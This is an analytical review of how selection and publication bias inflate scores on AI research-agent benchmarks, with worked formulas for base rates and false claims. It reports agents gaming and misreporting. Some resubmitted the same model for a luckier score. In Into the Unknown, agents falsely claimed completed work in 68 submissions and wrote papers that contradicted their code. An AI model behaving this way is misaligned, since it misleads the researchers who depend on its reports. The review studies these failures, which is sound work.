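The model does more than choose the newer idea, since it was right on most pairs where the older one won. But its overall accuracy of 77.1% depends on how often newer ideas win, so 65.4% is a better guide for a researcher choosing between two new ideas. Differences in difficulty do not explain the gap, because accuracy on the pairs with the closest scores was still 79.6% when the newer idea won and about 63% when both ideas were from the same year.

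Mule and colleagues also tested their models, without retraining, on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. The best scored 67.5%, compared with 77% for the system that had trained on pairs from single papers. Some of that difference may come from that system learning to recognise a paper's own method, but it also used a much larger model and could search the literature. On 705 recent pairs from outside language processing, none of the models tested reached 50%.

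Both ideas in a leaderboard pair have a reported score, so the pairs exclude ideas that researchers abandoned before reporting one. The lower-scoring idea in a pair isn't necessarily a dead end, since it may have been the best available when it was published.

### Proposals that reviewers rated poorly

ICLR makes its submissions and reviews public, so researchers can also study papers that reviewers disliked. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and selected 1,099 on which reviewers broadly agreed. Reviewers rated 641 of them high for soundness and 458 low. The benchmark omits submissions rated in between, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

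A language model reconstructed the original proposal from each paper, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments but removing the results. Twelve models, including that one, then judged whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. In one proposal that received low marks, the authors planned to test whether the absolute value function would improve neural networks. They hoped it would help with generating images, but planned to try it only on small networks and a standard set of handwritten digits.

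With a standard prompt, the models judged 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 91.8% of the high-soundness ones to be sound. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval fell to 19.9% for low-soundness proposals and 36.2% for high-soundness ones. The gap between the two groups was about 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so on average the strict prompt lowered approval without making the models better at telling the groups apart. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with a gap that widened from 25 to 39 points.

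A filter this weak would save little work if most proposals were unsound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are sound. With the standard prompt, the models would approve about 92 sound proposals and 666 unsound ones, so 12% of the approved proposals would be sound, compared with 10% before filtering. With the strict prompt, 17% of the approved proposals would be sound, but the models would reject 64 of the 100 sound proposals.

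The reviewers had seen the results when they marked the proposals, but the models had not. To check whether this explained the disagreement, Ho and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results, one researcher per proposal. Within this set, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved of those the reviewers had marked unsound. The models could spot blatant faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 high-soundness proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

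The low-soundness proposals are work that a leading conference would probably reject. Wen's conference papers and most rediscovery tasks include no such work. The proposals show that a model can look good at recognising promising research if the test contains few bad proposals. For example, a model that approved everything would be right on all 641 high-soundness proposals.

However, the soundness marks measure how well the experiments test an idea, so a poorly tested idea may still work, and a careful experiment may find that an idea is useless. The 74.0% therefore cannot serve as the false claim rate.

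Work that nobody submitted is also still missing. Ho and colleagues could include a badly designed study because its authors had submitted it to a conference. If nine laboratories find no improvement and don't write up the result, reviewers have no paper to assess.

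## Experiment logs that keep the failures

When a laboratory abandons an idea, it often leaves no public record. An AI agent that runs experiments in a loop usually leaves one, because the software around it logs every change and its result. These logs are the closest thing machine learning has to a full count of attempts. Their success rates range from 3% to 70%, largely because they count different things.

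### Seven hundred changes to one program

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy described a system called autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy's agent tried about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%.

The agent tries to improve a program that trains a small language model. It can edit a single file, which contains the model's design and training procedure, but it can't change the data or the scoring. After each edit it trains the model for five minutes and measures the validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on text it did not train on. If the loss falls, the edited program becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version and tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* from Garry's List.

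A change that helps in a five-minute run may be useless in a longer one. Karpathy therefore applied the 20 changes found on a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one (*Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*). The larger model then reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in 11% less training time. This is good evidence that the 20 include real improvements, since changes that scored well only by luck would not speed up the larger model. But the 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes, so it can't show that each one helps.

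Some critics told Karpathy that the system was a version of AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. If the critics are even partly right, a low success rate is unsurprising, because most trials in a search over settings fail, and few researchers would call each setting a separate idea.

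Shorter runs of autoresearch have kept a larger share of changes. Garry's List reproduces a chart from Karpathy's repository that shows 83 experiments, 15 of them kept. Both counts include the original program, so the agent kept 14 of 82 changes (17%). In *Autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026), an agent ran for 24 hours, kept 29 of 198 changes (15%), and lowered the validation loss by 2.3%.

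### Why 3% is not the base rate

The 3% mixes the base rate π with the agent's recovery rate s and its false claim rate f. If every experiment tested a separate direction, the share of changes the agent kept would be

share kept = πs + (1 − π)f

where f is the share of useless changes that pass the test. Suppose 10% of the changes could work, the agent gets 30% of those to work, and no useless change passes. The agent keeps 3%. It also keeps 3% if only 1% of the changes could work, it succeeds with all of them, and 2% of the useless ones pass. The base rate is ten times higher in one case than in the other, and the log looks the same.

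Useless changes can look like improvements because training involves randomness. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) repeated five-minute autoresearch runs of an unchanged program on a Mac mini, with different random starting weights, and found that the validation loss had a standard deviation of 0.038. The agent described in SkyPilot's *Scaling Autoresearch* lowered the loss by 0.029 in total, over about 910 experiments. SkyPilot's scores were probably less noisy, because it used much faster chips, which fit more training into five minutes. *Who Moved the Frontier?* also cites an estimate from a similar benchmark, based on 693 runs of unchanged code, that testing each change with a single run would accept about one useless change in seven.

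Autoresearch's rule is stricter in one way, because a change has to beat the best score so far. Suppose all 700 changes were useless and the scores differed only by luck. The hundredth change would have a 1 in 101 chance of being kept, because it would need the best of 101 scores, including the original program's. Adding these chances for all 700 changes gives about six false improvements. A run with real improvements could keep more false ones, since a better program may set a new best score without much luck, and later changes could then beat that score by chance more easily.

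Prime Intellect's speedrun agents had kept some changes that made their program worse. The team found this when it had Claude Code remove components one at a time and retune some settings. The program then needed about 20 fewer training steps, partly because the harmful components were gone.

An agent can also log a productive direction as a failure. Prime Intellect's agents dropped an optimiser called SOAP in their first session, but the best programs from the last session use a version of it. The agents may have dropped SOAP too early, because they did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimiser. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) also points out that an agent that must keep or revert one change at a time can accept only changes that help immediately. If two changes work only in combination, the agent tests each alone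 and rejects both. SkyPilot's agent found some of these interactions because its 16 chips let it test 10 to 13 combinations at a time.

The number of experiments in a log is also different from the number of directions the agent tried. SkyPilot's agent tested six model widths in one batch and picked the best, which is one success in six experiments but all within a single productive direction. Many edits are very small. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) gives examples from autoresearch logs, including a change to one optimiser setting from 0.95 to 0.97. The agent explored many kinds of change in the first 60 or so experiments, but the main problem the paper describes is that these loops later narrow to a few. Several hundred experiments may therefore cover only a handful of directions.

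Finally, the share depends on how good the program was at the start. Karpathy was surprised that the agent found anything, because he thought *nanochat*, his project for training small language models, was already fairly well tuned by hand. The project's leaderboard supports this. Between late January and 4 March 2026, contributors cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 3.04 hours to 2.02. The largest single saving, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a different dataset, which an agent that can edit only the training code could not have tried.

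Success also gets rarer within a run, as the agent uses up the easy improvements. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses logs from AutoSOTA, another system in which agents repeatedly modify a program to improve a metric. In the first two iterations, 70% of the modifications helped. From the sixth iteration on, 43% did, and the average gain from a successful modification fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Karpathy's much longer run might have had a higher success rate if he had stopped it after the first night.

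### Ideas that took a hundred hours each

The unpublished ideas that Si and colleagues tested fit the definition of a direction more closely. The team assigned the human and AI ideas to 43 researchers at random, so the researchers could not pick the ones they thought most likely to work. Each researcher wrote a short paper on the results, good or bad. They spent about 103 hours on each idea, which gave them time to fix bugs and retune a method that failed at first.

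Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers had rated the model's ideas above the human ones. Afterwards, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, which closed the gap. This suggests that π may depend on who proposes the ideas, and that reviewers are poor at estimating it in advance.

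However, a review score does not show whether an idea beat its baseline. The 63.6% that Wen and colleagues report for these ideas does not show this either, because it is their system's accuracy at picking the winner. The share of ideas that won would be a better guide to π than any of the autoresearch shares, but it would apply only to new ways of prompting language models.

### Four attempts at a whole paper

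In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked AI agents to turn each of four ideas into a finished paper, and three of the four attempts failed. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments.

The failures say little about the ideas, because the agents never tested them properly:

| Idea | What went wrong |
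|---|---|
| Getting agents to coordinate with partners they have not trained with | The coding agent drifted from the plan and fell back on familiar software and methods |
| Planning inside a learned simulation of an uncertain world | Training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the method with a simpler one |
| Training such a simulation to match what matters perceptually instead of every detail | The agent made an error in rebuilding the baseline, then kept simplifying the program instead of finding the cause |

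Trehan and Chopra also blame poor experimental design for the second failure. In rediscovery-benchmark terms, all three attempts show a low recovery rate s and leave π unknown. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

The fourth idea was to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The agents found that the method does not work reliably and wrote a paper explaining why. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors. The agents' success rate is therefore one in four if an accepted paper counts as success, but zero if the method has to work.

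Even these four attempts had already been through several rounds of selection. Trehan and Chopra started with more than 135 papers in three fields, had an agent generate up to 15 ideas per field, and used AI reviewers to shortlist three per field. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers which ideas were good and feasible. Their count excludes every idea rejected at those stages.

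### Methods tried by alignment agents

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a much larger set of attempts. Its agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and look for training methods that reduce a fault such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a small open model. Five agents work on each fault in parallel and share their results. Each agent describes its method in writing before training, and the system locks the description so the agent can't reinterpret the idea after seeing the score. Training takes about 30 minutes.

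The number of methods per fault ranged from 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) to 221 for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues give a total of 1,601, although the counts in their chart add up to 1,660. The best method closed 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score for reward hacking, and 26% for sycophancy. They do not report how many of the methods helped in these ten main runs.

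It does give counts for two other runs, in which agents spent a week trying to reduce ten faults at once in larger models. On a model with 32 billion parameters, 116 of 340 submissions (34%) improved all ten safety measures, compared with 141 of 227 (62%) on a model with 72 billion parameters.

Some of those submissions had side effects, most often making the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 submissions in the smaller model's run and 90 in the larger one's, but they do not say how many of these had improved all ten measures. The share that improved all ten and passed the checks is therefore between 13% and 34% for the smaller model and between 22% and 60% for the larger.

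These shares are much higher than autoresearch's partly because a method only had to beat the untrained model, while autoresearch counts a change as a success only if it beats the best version so far. In the larger model's run, the winning method came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. All 112 would be failures under autoresearch's rule, even those that improved all ten measures.

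The attempts were also far from independent. In the main runs, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the 221 attempts are closer to tests of one idea than of 221 different ones. A few were not even new attempts. Chen and colleagues caught 26 cases of agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

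For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 written ideas on seven of the faults. An idea scored zero if it failed to improve every benchmark used for that fault, or if it damaged the model's general abilities. All ten human ideas for social bias, power seeking and reward hacking scored zero, so at most 20 of the 30 (67%) succeeded. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, so some of the ten might have worked after a few more tries.

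### Which shares can be compared

| Source | Unit of attempt | Definition of success | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, on Karpathy's two-day run | Change to a training program | Beats the best version so far | About 20 of 700 | 3% |
| Garry's List, on the repository's chart | Change to a training program | Beats the best version so far | 14 of 82 | 17% |
| Belio | Change to a training program | Beats the best version so far | 29 of 198 | 15% |
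| *Rehearse*, iterations 1–2 | Modification to a program | Improves the metric | Only the share given | 70% |
| *Rehearse*, iteration 6 onwards | Modification to a program | Improves the metric | Only the share given | 43% |
| Si and colleagues | Research idea, about 103 hours' work | Beats its baseline | No count of wins | Unknown |
| Trehan and Chopra | Whole research paper | A conference accepts the paper | 1 of 4 | 25% |
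| Chen and colleagues, ten main runs | Training method | Improves every benchmark for one fault | Unknown, of 1,601 | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues, 32-billion model | Training method | Improves all ten safety measures | 116 of 340 | 34% |
| Chen and colleagues, 72-billion model | Training method | Improves all ten safety measures | 141 of 227 | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues, human ideas | Written idea, no revision | Improves every benchmark without harming abilities | At most 20 of 30 | At most 67% |

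The three autoresearch shares are comparable because they use the same unit and the same rule. Differences between them could come from the length of the run, the hardware or the starting program. The two shares from *Rehearse* are also comparable, as are the two from Chen and colleagues' week-long runs, though those runs used different models with different starting scores.

Success rates from these groups can't be safely compared, even when the numbers match. One speedrun contributor told METR that about one idea in 30 had worked, which is also 3%, but that figure comes from a person's memory of their ideas, while Karpathy's comes from a log of an agent's edits. Trehan and Chopra's 25% is too uncertain for any comparison, because one success in four attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Any of these shares could be used as π to correct a benchmark score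 only if the benchmark's tasks were comparable in size to the attempts in the log, and a published finding is usually much larger than one edit to a training program.

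## Tests on questions with no published answer

Benchmark builders can avoid some of the selection in rediscovery tasks by using questions with no published answer. Two groups did this in 2026, and agents did badly in both tests. A third group measured how often models can guess a published result without doing any research.

### Two unpublished conference submissions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduce what they call shadow evaluations. They take the central question of a paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot have memorised the paper's findings and cannot look them up.

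Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether a language model's "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns users when a certain kind of model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credits for computing.

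The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented computers. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when the agents first tested those hypotheses.

### Ideas dropped too early, projects too late

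The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left but did not look for another approach. It argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. It revised the paper through ten rounds of AI review, each ending in a "weak reject".

The persona agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods. The first looked promising in a quick test, so the agent settled on it after five hours and ignored the other two. A later comparison with a rival method on equal terms overturned the paper's main claim, but the agent continued the project with narrower claims. David Africa, one of the authors who reviewed its work, said that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

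The agents therefore gave up on ideas too quickly and stayed with failing projects too long. A supervisor like Station's might have made them persist with ideas, but it might also have kept them on failing projects even longer. Both agents could have given the question to a subagent that had not seen the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

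It is harder to say whether the detector agent should have kept looking, because that depends on whether a working detector exists. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". He also wrote that, in his experience, those signals don't work. The agent was apparently right about the signals it tested but claimed more than those failures showed. It also had to submit a paper and could not report that it had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed it towards a negative result.

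The background supplied with the question also included the hint that a detector that ignores the special features of these models "is leaving signal on the table". An agent that took this literally would have kept searching, as it might on a rediscovery task.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent explored for longer and found a dataset with real changes to test its ideas on, but it spent most of its money trying different hypotheses. It ran out after about two days, with another negative result and no new contribution. More than one model has therefore failed on this question, although stronger models have appeared since.

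The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in passing that the agent had missed the point of his group's paper. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also warn in their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that their known views on self-improving AI could have influenced the work. These biases probably did not decide the outcome, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and AI reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human reviewers.

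Neither question had been peer reviewed, so reviewers' preference for positive results had not yet filtered them. But both came from projects that had gone well enough for the research groups to submit a paper. Questions that the same groups abandoned that year could not have been selected.

### Fifteen follow-ups that nobody had tried

Lee and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* tests agents on research that nobody had yet done. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, carries out the proposed follow-up and writes a paper about it.

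Without a known answer to compare against, the scientists had to decide beforehand what a successful follow-up would need. An AI judge then checks each submission against three conditions:

| Condition | What the submission needs |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Claims and numbers that match the code and logs, with nothing invented |
| Completeness | All the required files and records |
| Sufficiency | Work that meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up |

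Lee and colleagues could include questions with no number to improve because they checked conditions instead of a single score. About half of the 15 directions are exploratory in this sense. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and another is to test whether adding a missing interaction to a simulation makes it reproduce the behaviour of a plasma. The agent has to work out which experiment would settle the question. Publication bias matters less for such questions because a negative result, such as the simulation still failing, also answers them.

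The other directions require an improvement, and nobody knows whether one is possible. One scientist wanted a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs functions faster than two existing methods. To count as the strongest result, the new method must match their accuracy with at most half the measurements on at least four of five test functions. ResearchGym's withheld method proves that the baseline can be beaten, but here the largest possible reduction in measurements might be 20%, and an agent that achieved it would still not meet the threshold.

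### None of 135 submissions passed

Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions. Of their 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete and none was sufficient, so none met all three conditions. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 directions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. The judge found that the paper did not match its code in 90 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work in 68.

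The zero understates the agents' performance, because a submission fails if it misses a single item. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items on completeness and sufficiency. If there were 20 of these items and it passed each independently at that rate, it would pass all 20 only 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra's work was sufficient on 4 of the 15 directions. Many failures also had little to do with discovery. The judge faulted 128 submissions for inadequate files or records, such as a missing plan written before the experiments, and 83 for missing a scientific target.

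GPT-6 Astra, which got the top score, was also the judge. To check its marking, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess AI-written papers on the scientists' own research directions. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. This is good evidence that the judge catches real faults, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict, since a judge that failed every paper would also have agreed with every criticism.

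Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs and found insufficient backtracking in 34. In these runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or carried on with an inferior solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to improve a model of the forces between atoms. Its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. The agent tried many times to improve the method, which still needed too much data and did worse on three other metals, and then wrote the paper anyway.

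Calling this insufficient backtracking assumes that a better method was within reach. If none existed, it was sensible to stop and report the result. Lee and colleagues say they object to the decision to stop, not to negative findings as such. But they can't tell how often stopping was a mistake on a question nobody has answered. It is also not obvious that more time helped, since an agent's longest runs did not pass a larger share of the items than its shorter ones.

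Some selection also remains in the choice of directions. The scientists had to propose work that could be published "if executed well", so they left out anything they considered hopeless. For the eight older source papers, Lee and colleagues also required the work to be well cited. Experts can misjudge ideas, as Si and colleagues found, so some of the 15 directions may be dead ends. Until someone finds out which, nobody can calculate the recovery rate s or the false claim rate f from these submissions. The 68 false claims of completed work are separate from f because they concern what the agent did, not whether the direction works.

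### Why the low scores do not measure publication bias

Station recovered 62.7% of the findings in its source papers on average, whereas none of the agents in *Into the Unknown* produced a valid paper. It would be a mistake to put that gap down to publication bias, because the tests differ in almost everything else:

| Test | Agents | Length of a run | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Six working together, on models from three companies | 300 rounds of messages | Share of about ten listed findings recovered |
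| Shadow evaluations | One, with subagents | Six days | The original author would accept the paper |
| *Into the Unknown* | Nine, each working separately | No time limit | The submission passes every item |

Station does not penalize agents for a badly written report or a missing log, though either could make a submission to *Into the Unknown* fail. In the shadow evaluations, reviewers judged whether each paper deserved acceptance, so they could reject a paper even if the agent had recovered several of the reviewers' own findings.

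Opus 4.8 had very different integrity results on two tests that both used unpublished questions. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had misrepresented experiments in its two final papers, but it failed *Into the Unknown*'s integrity check on all 15 directions. The difference presumably comes from the tasks, the agent software and how each group defined misconduct.

Agents can also score low on tasks that people have already done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents have to invent a training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, even though this task has the same selection for success as any rediscovery task.

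To measure the effect of publication bias, researchers would need to vary the selection and keep everything else the same. Suppose several laboratories register 200 questions before starting work and track every one. Two years later, 40 have led to a published success. One agent attempts all 200 in their original wording, with the same budget for each, and the graders don't know on which questions the laboratories succeeded. The agent reaches a true finding on 24 of the 40, and on 6 others where the laboratories had failed. It would score 60% on a benchmark built from the published papers but 15% on all 200 questions, a 45-point difference due entirely to selection.

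Measuring the effect of hints requires a separate experiment, because the agent in this example did not know which questions had succeeded. Researchers could run the 40 successful questions again, telling some copies of the agent that each question had led to a published finding and other copies that most questions in the set had led nowhere. If the first group recovered 24 findings and the second 20, knowing that an answer existed would have raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points.

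A smaller version could build on shadow evaluations. Each group of authors would supply one question that led to a submission and one that they had abandoned. Both questions would get the same agent, budget and reviewers. Some abandoned questions would prove productive, since researchers also drop projects when they run out of time or someone leaves. The authors would also have to write both questions without revealing which one they had abandoned.

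### Guessing the result without any data

Researchers can already measure how much of an answer a model can guess from the question. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) contains 25 rediscovery tasks based on biomedical studies published between July and September 2026, after the stated knowledge cutoffs of all eight models tested. Most of the studies analyse public health data, such as national surveys and reports of drug side effects. The agent must find the data, analyse them and report an estimate. It passes if the estimate lies within the original study's 95% confidence interval or, for some questions, if the agent gets the direction and statistical significance of an association right.

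As a control, each model also attempted every task without data or tools. It was given the same question and answer form and had to predict the result from its training alone. Subtracting the control score from the score with data gives a rough measure of how much the research added.

Without data, the models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks. With data, they passed between 56% and 95%, an average gain of 47 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra rose from 51% to 95%, so guessing could account for more than half of its final score. Research clearly helped all eight models, but if they had been tested only with data, readers might have attributed their entire scores to research.

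Li and colleagues made the tasks harder to guess, which probably lowered the control scores. They had GPT-6 Sol predict the findings of 2,131 candidate papers from the questions alone, and gave lower priority to papers whose results it predicted correctly. They also favoured null results and unusual pairings of causes and effects, which partly counteracts publication bias.

The predictions for all 2,131 papers show that bias more clearly. GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of the findings that reported an effect, but only 16% of the null findings. It predicted a significant effect for 61% of the null findings. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because the model said it did not know the results of 85% of the papers, and it predicted the effects reported in those papers almost as accurately as those in the full set. Li and colleagues conclude that its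 guesses "reproduce publication bias".

That pattern may be partly due to the model's instructions, which were to bet on a result and not to answer "null" merely because it was unsure. Betting on an effect was also a good strategy, because about 94% of the findings with a direction to predict were effects. With that mix, the model was right about 79% of the time. If half of the findings had been null and its accuracy on each kind had stayed the same, it would have been right about 50% of the time. Counting every "not significant" prediction as correct for a null finding, whatever direction the model named, would raise that 50% to about 61%.

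Unpublished null results might be easier to guess than published ones, because journals may be more likely to publish null results that are surprising. The calculation therefore shows how much the mix of findings can matter, but not how well the model would do on everything researchers tried.

Even with data, an agent can lose marks on a null result because of the answer form. One study found no clear association between serum magnesium and depression (odds ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.03). The open-weight model GLM 5.3 calculated nearly identical numbers and correctly reported no significant association. But on the form it entered the direction as "negative", which did not match the paper's answer.

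These percentages may not apply to machine learning, since predictability varied by subject even among the biomedical studies. GPT-6 Sol guessed 97% of the effects found in a database of drug side effects, but 62% of those in studies that used genetic variation to look for causes. Machine-learning findings could be easier to guess than either if the question reveals the effect, as some of FIRE-Bench's do, or harder if they depend on details of a new method. The control would be easy to use in machine learning, since it needs no experiments and only one extra answer from the model for each task.

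## Correcting a score for the directions that fail

A rediscovery score estimates only the recovery rate s. Anyone deciding whether to use the agent for research also needs to know how many of its attempts will end in a true finding, and how often it is right when it reports one. Both are easy to calculate from s, the base rate π and the false claim rate f, but π and f are hard to estimate.

### Yield and the share of claims that are true

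Suppose an agent works on N directions. Of these, πN are productive, and the agent reaches the finding on a share s of them. The other (1 − π)N are dead ends, and it reports a success on a share f of those. Dividing by N gives

yield = πs

share of reported successes that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For example, an agent might have s = 0.6 and f = 0.3 in a field where π = 0.1. Out of 1,000 directions, 100 are productive, and the agent makes true findings in 60 of them, a yield of 6%. It also reports false successes in 270 of the 900 dead ends, so only 60 of its 330 claims (18%) are true. The next table shows the same agent in different fields.

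| Base rate π | Yield | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (a rediscovery benchmark) | 60% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 6% |

When dead ends are common, reducing false claims raises the share of true claims more than improving the recovery rate does. At π = 0.1, raising s from 0.6 to 1 would lift that share from 18% to 27%. Cutting f from 0.3 to 0.05 instead would lift it to 57%, but would not change the agent's rediscovery score.

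Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the formula for the share of claims that are true to medical research, with a study's statistical power as s and its false positive rate as f. He also extended it to several teams testing the same question, where one success is enough for a paper. A single agent can produce the same effect by trying a direction n times and reporting the best result. If the tries are independent, s becomes 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ and f becomes 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For example, five tries raise an agent's s from 0.6 to 0.99 and its f from 0.05 to 0.23. Its benchmark score rises from 60% to 99%, but at π = 0.1 the share of its claims that are true falls from 57% to 33%.

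Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they call Ioannidis's argument partly circular. They argue that his model weakens the evidence from studies so much that no study could give a finding more than modest support. Picking a value of f for an AI agent without measuring it creates the same problem, because the choice largely determines the answer.

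The formula also treats every direction as either productive or a dead end. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification in Ioannidis's model. Suppose the true effects of possible training changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one point. Then π is 50% if any gain counts, 16% if the gain must exceed one point, and 2% if it must exceed two. A value of π can therefore be used only with a benchmark that sets the same threshold.

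### Working back from published results

The published literature contains too many successes, but if the publication ratio r is known, the original share can be recovered. Suppose a share p of N attempts succeed, and researchers publish a success with probability a and a failure with probability b. They publish Npa successes and N(1 − p)b failures. Dividing one by the other, and writing r for a/b, gives

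published odds of success = p / (1 − p) × r

Psychology papers give a rough value of r. Results are positive in 96% of standard papers and 44% of Registered Reports, which are odds of 24 to 1 and 0.79 to 1. If selective publication is the only reason for the difference, r is 24 / 0.79, or about 30.

That estimate is fragile because only about six of the 152 standard papers had negative results, and three more would have brought r down to 20. *An Excess of Positive Results*, the comparison by Scheel and colleagues, names inflated false positive rates as a possible cause of the gap, so the estimate may also include failures that were reported as positive results.

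Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimate r without Registered Reports, mainly by using replications. If results were published regardless of outcome, an original experiment and an identical repeat would be interchangeable, so a significant original with an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If the first pairing is 30 times as common as the second, significant results are 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

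For laboratory experiments in economics, they find that significant results are more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, though the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 18 experiments. In psychology, significant results are over 100 times as likely to be published as results that miss even the looser 10% threshold. Minimum-wage studies that find job losses are only about three times as likely to be published as those with insignificant results. An older survey of therapy researchers, described in *Negativland*, also implies a ratio of three, since 66% of studies with positive outcomes were published, compared with 22% of the rest.

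Nobody has estimated r for machine learning, but the fluid-equation literature can illustrate the effect of different values. Its 76 claimed successes and 4 failures give published odds of 19 to 1, so the true share of successes is 19 / (19 + r). The last column counts only the claims that would survive a fair comparison, which the rough estimate given earlier puts at about 34.

| Assumed r | Missing failures, if every success was published | Attempts that claim success | Attempts that would survive a fair comparison |
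|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 86% | 39% |
| 10 | 36 | 66% | 29% |
| 30 | 116 | 39% | 17% |
| 100 | 396 | 16% | 7% |

These figures are an illustration. They use r from other fields and assume it is the same for every kind of success and failure. They also depend on there being four published failures. At an r of 30, the third column would be 46% with three failures and 34% with five. The figures describe attempts, so they are not base rates.

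Andrews and Kasy's replication method could give a better r for machine learning, because rerunning a program is much cheaper than repeating a psychology experiment. But the method would miss some of the field's main problems, because a repeat with the same weak baseline or the same test data can reproduce a false win.

Once r is known, their approach can also correct individual results for the winner's curse. In the economics data, 2 of the 18 experiments had confidence intervals that included zero before the correction, and 12 did afterwards. A benchmark builder could use this correction to lower a published target that an agent would otherwise need luck to reach.

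### From a success rate to a base rate

The share of attempts that an agent's log records as successes, here called k, equals πs + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives

π = (k − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. They wanted to estimate how many people have a disease when the test misses some cases and wrongly flags some healthy people. In their terms, s is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity.

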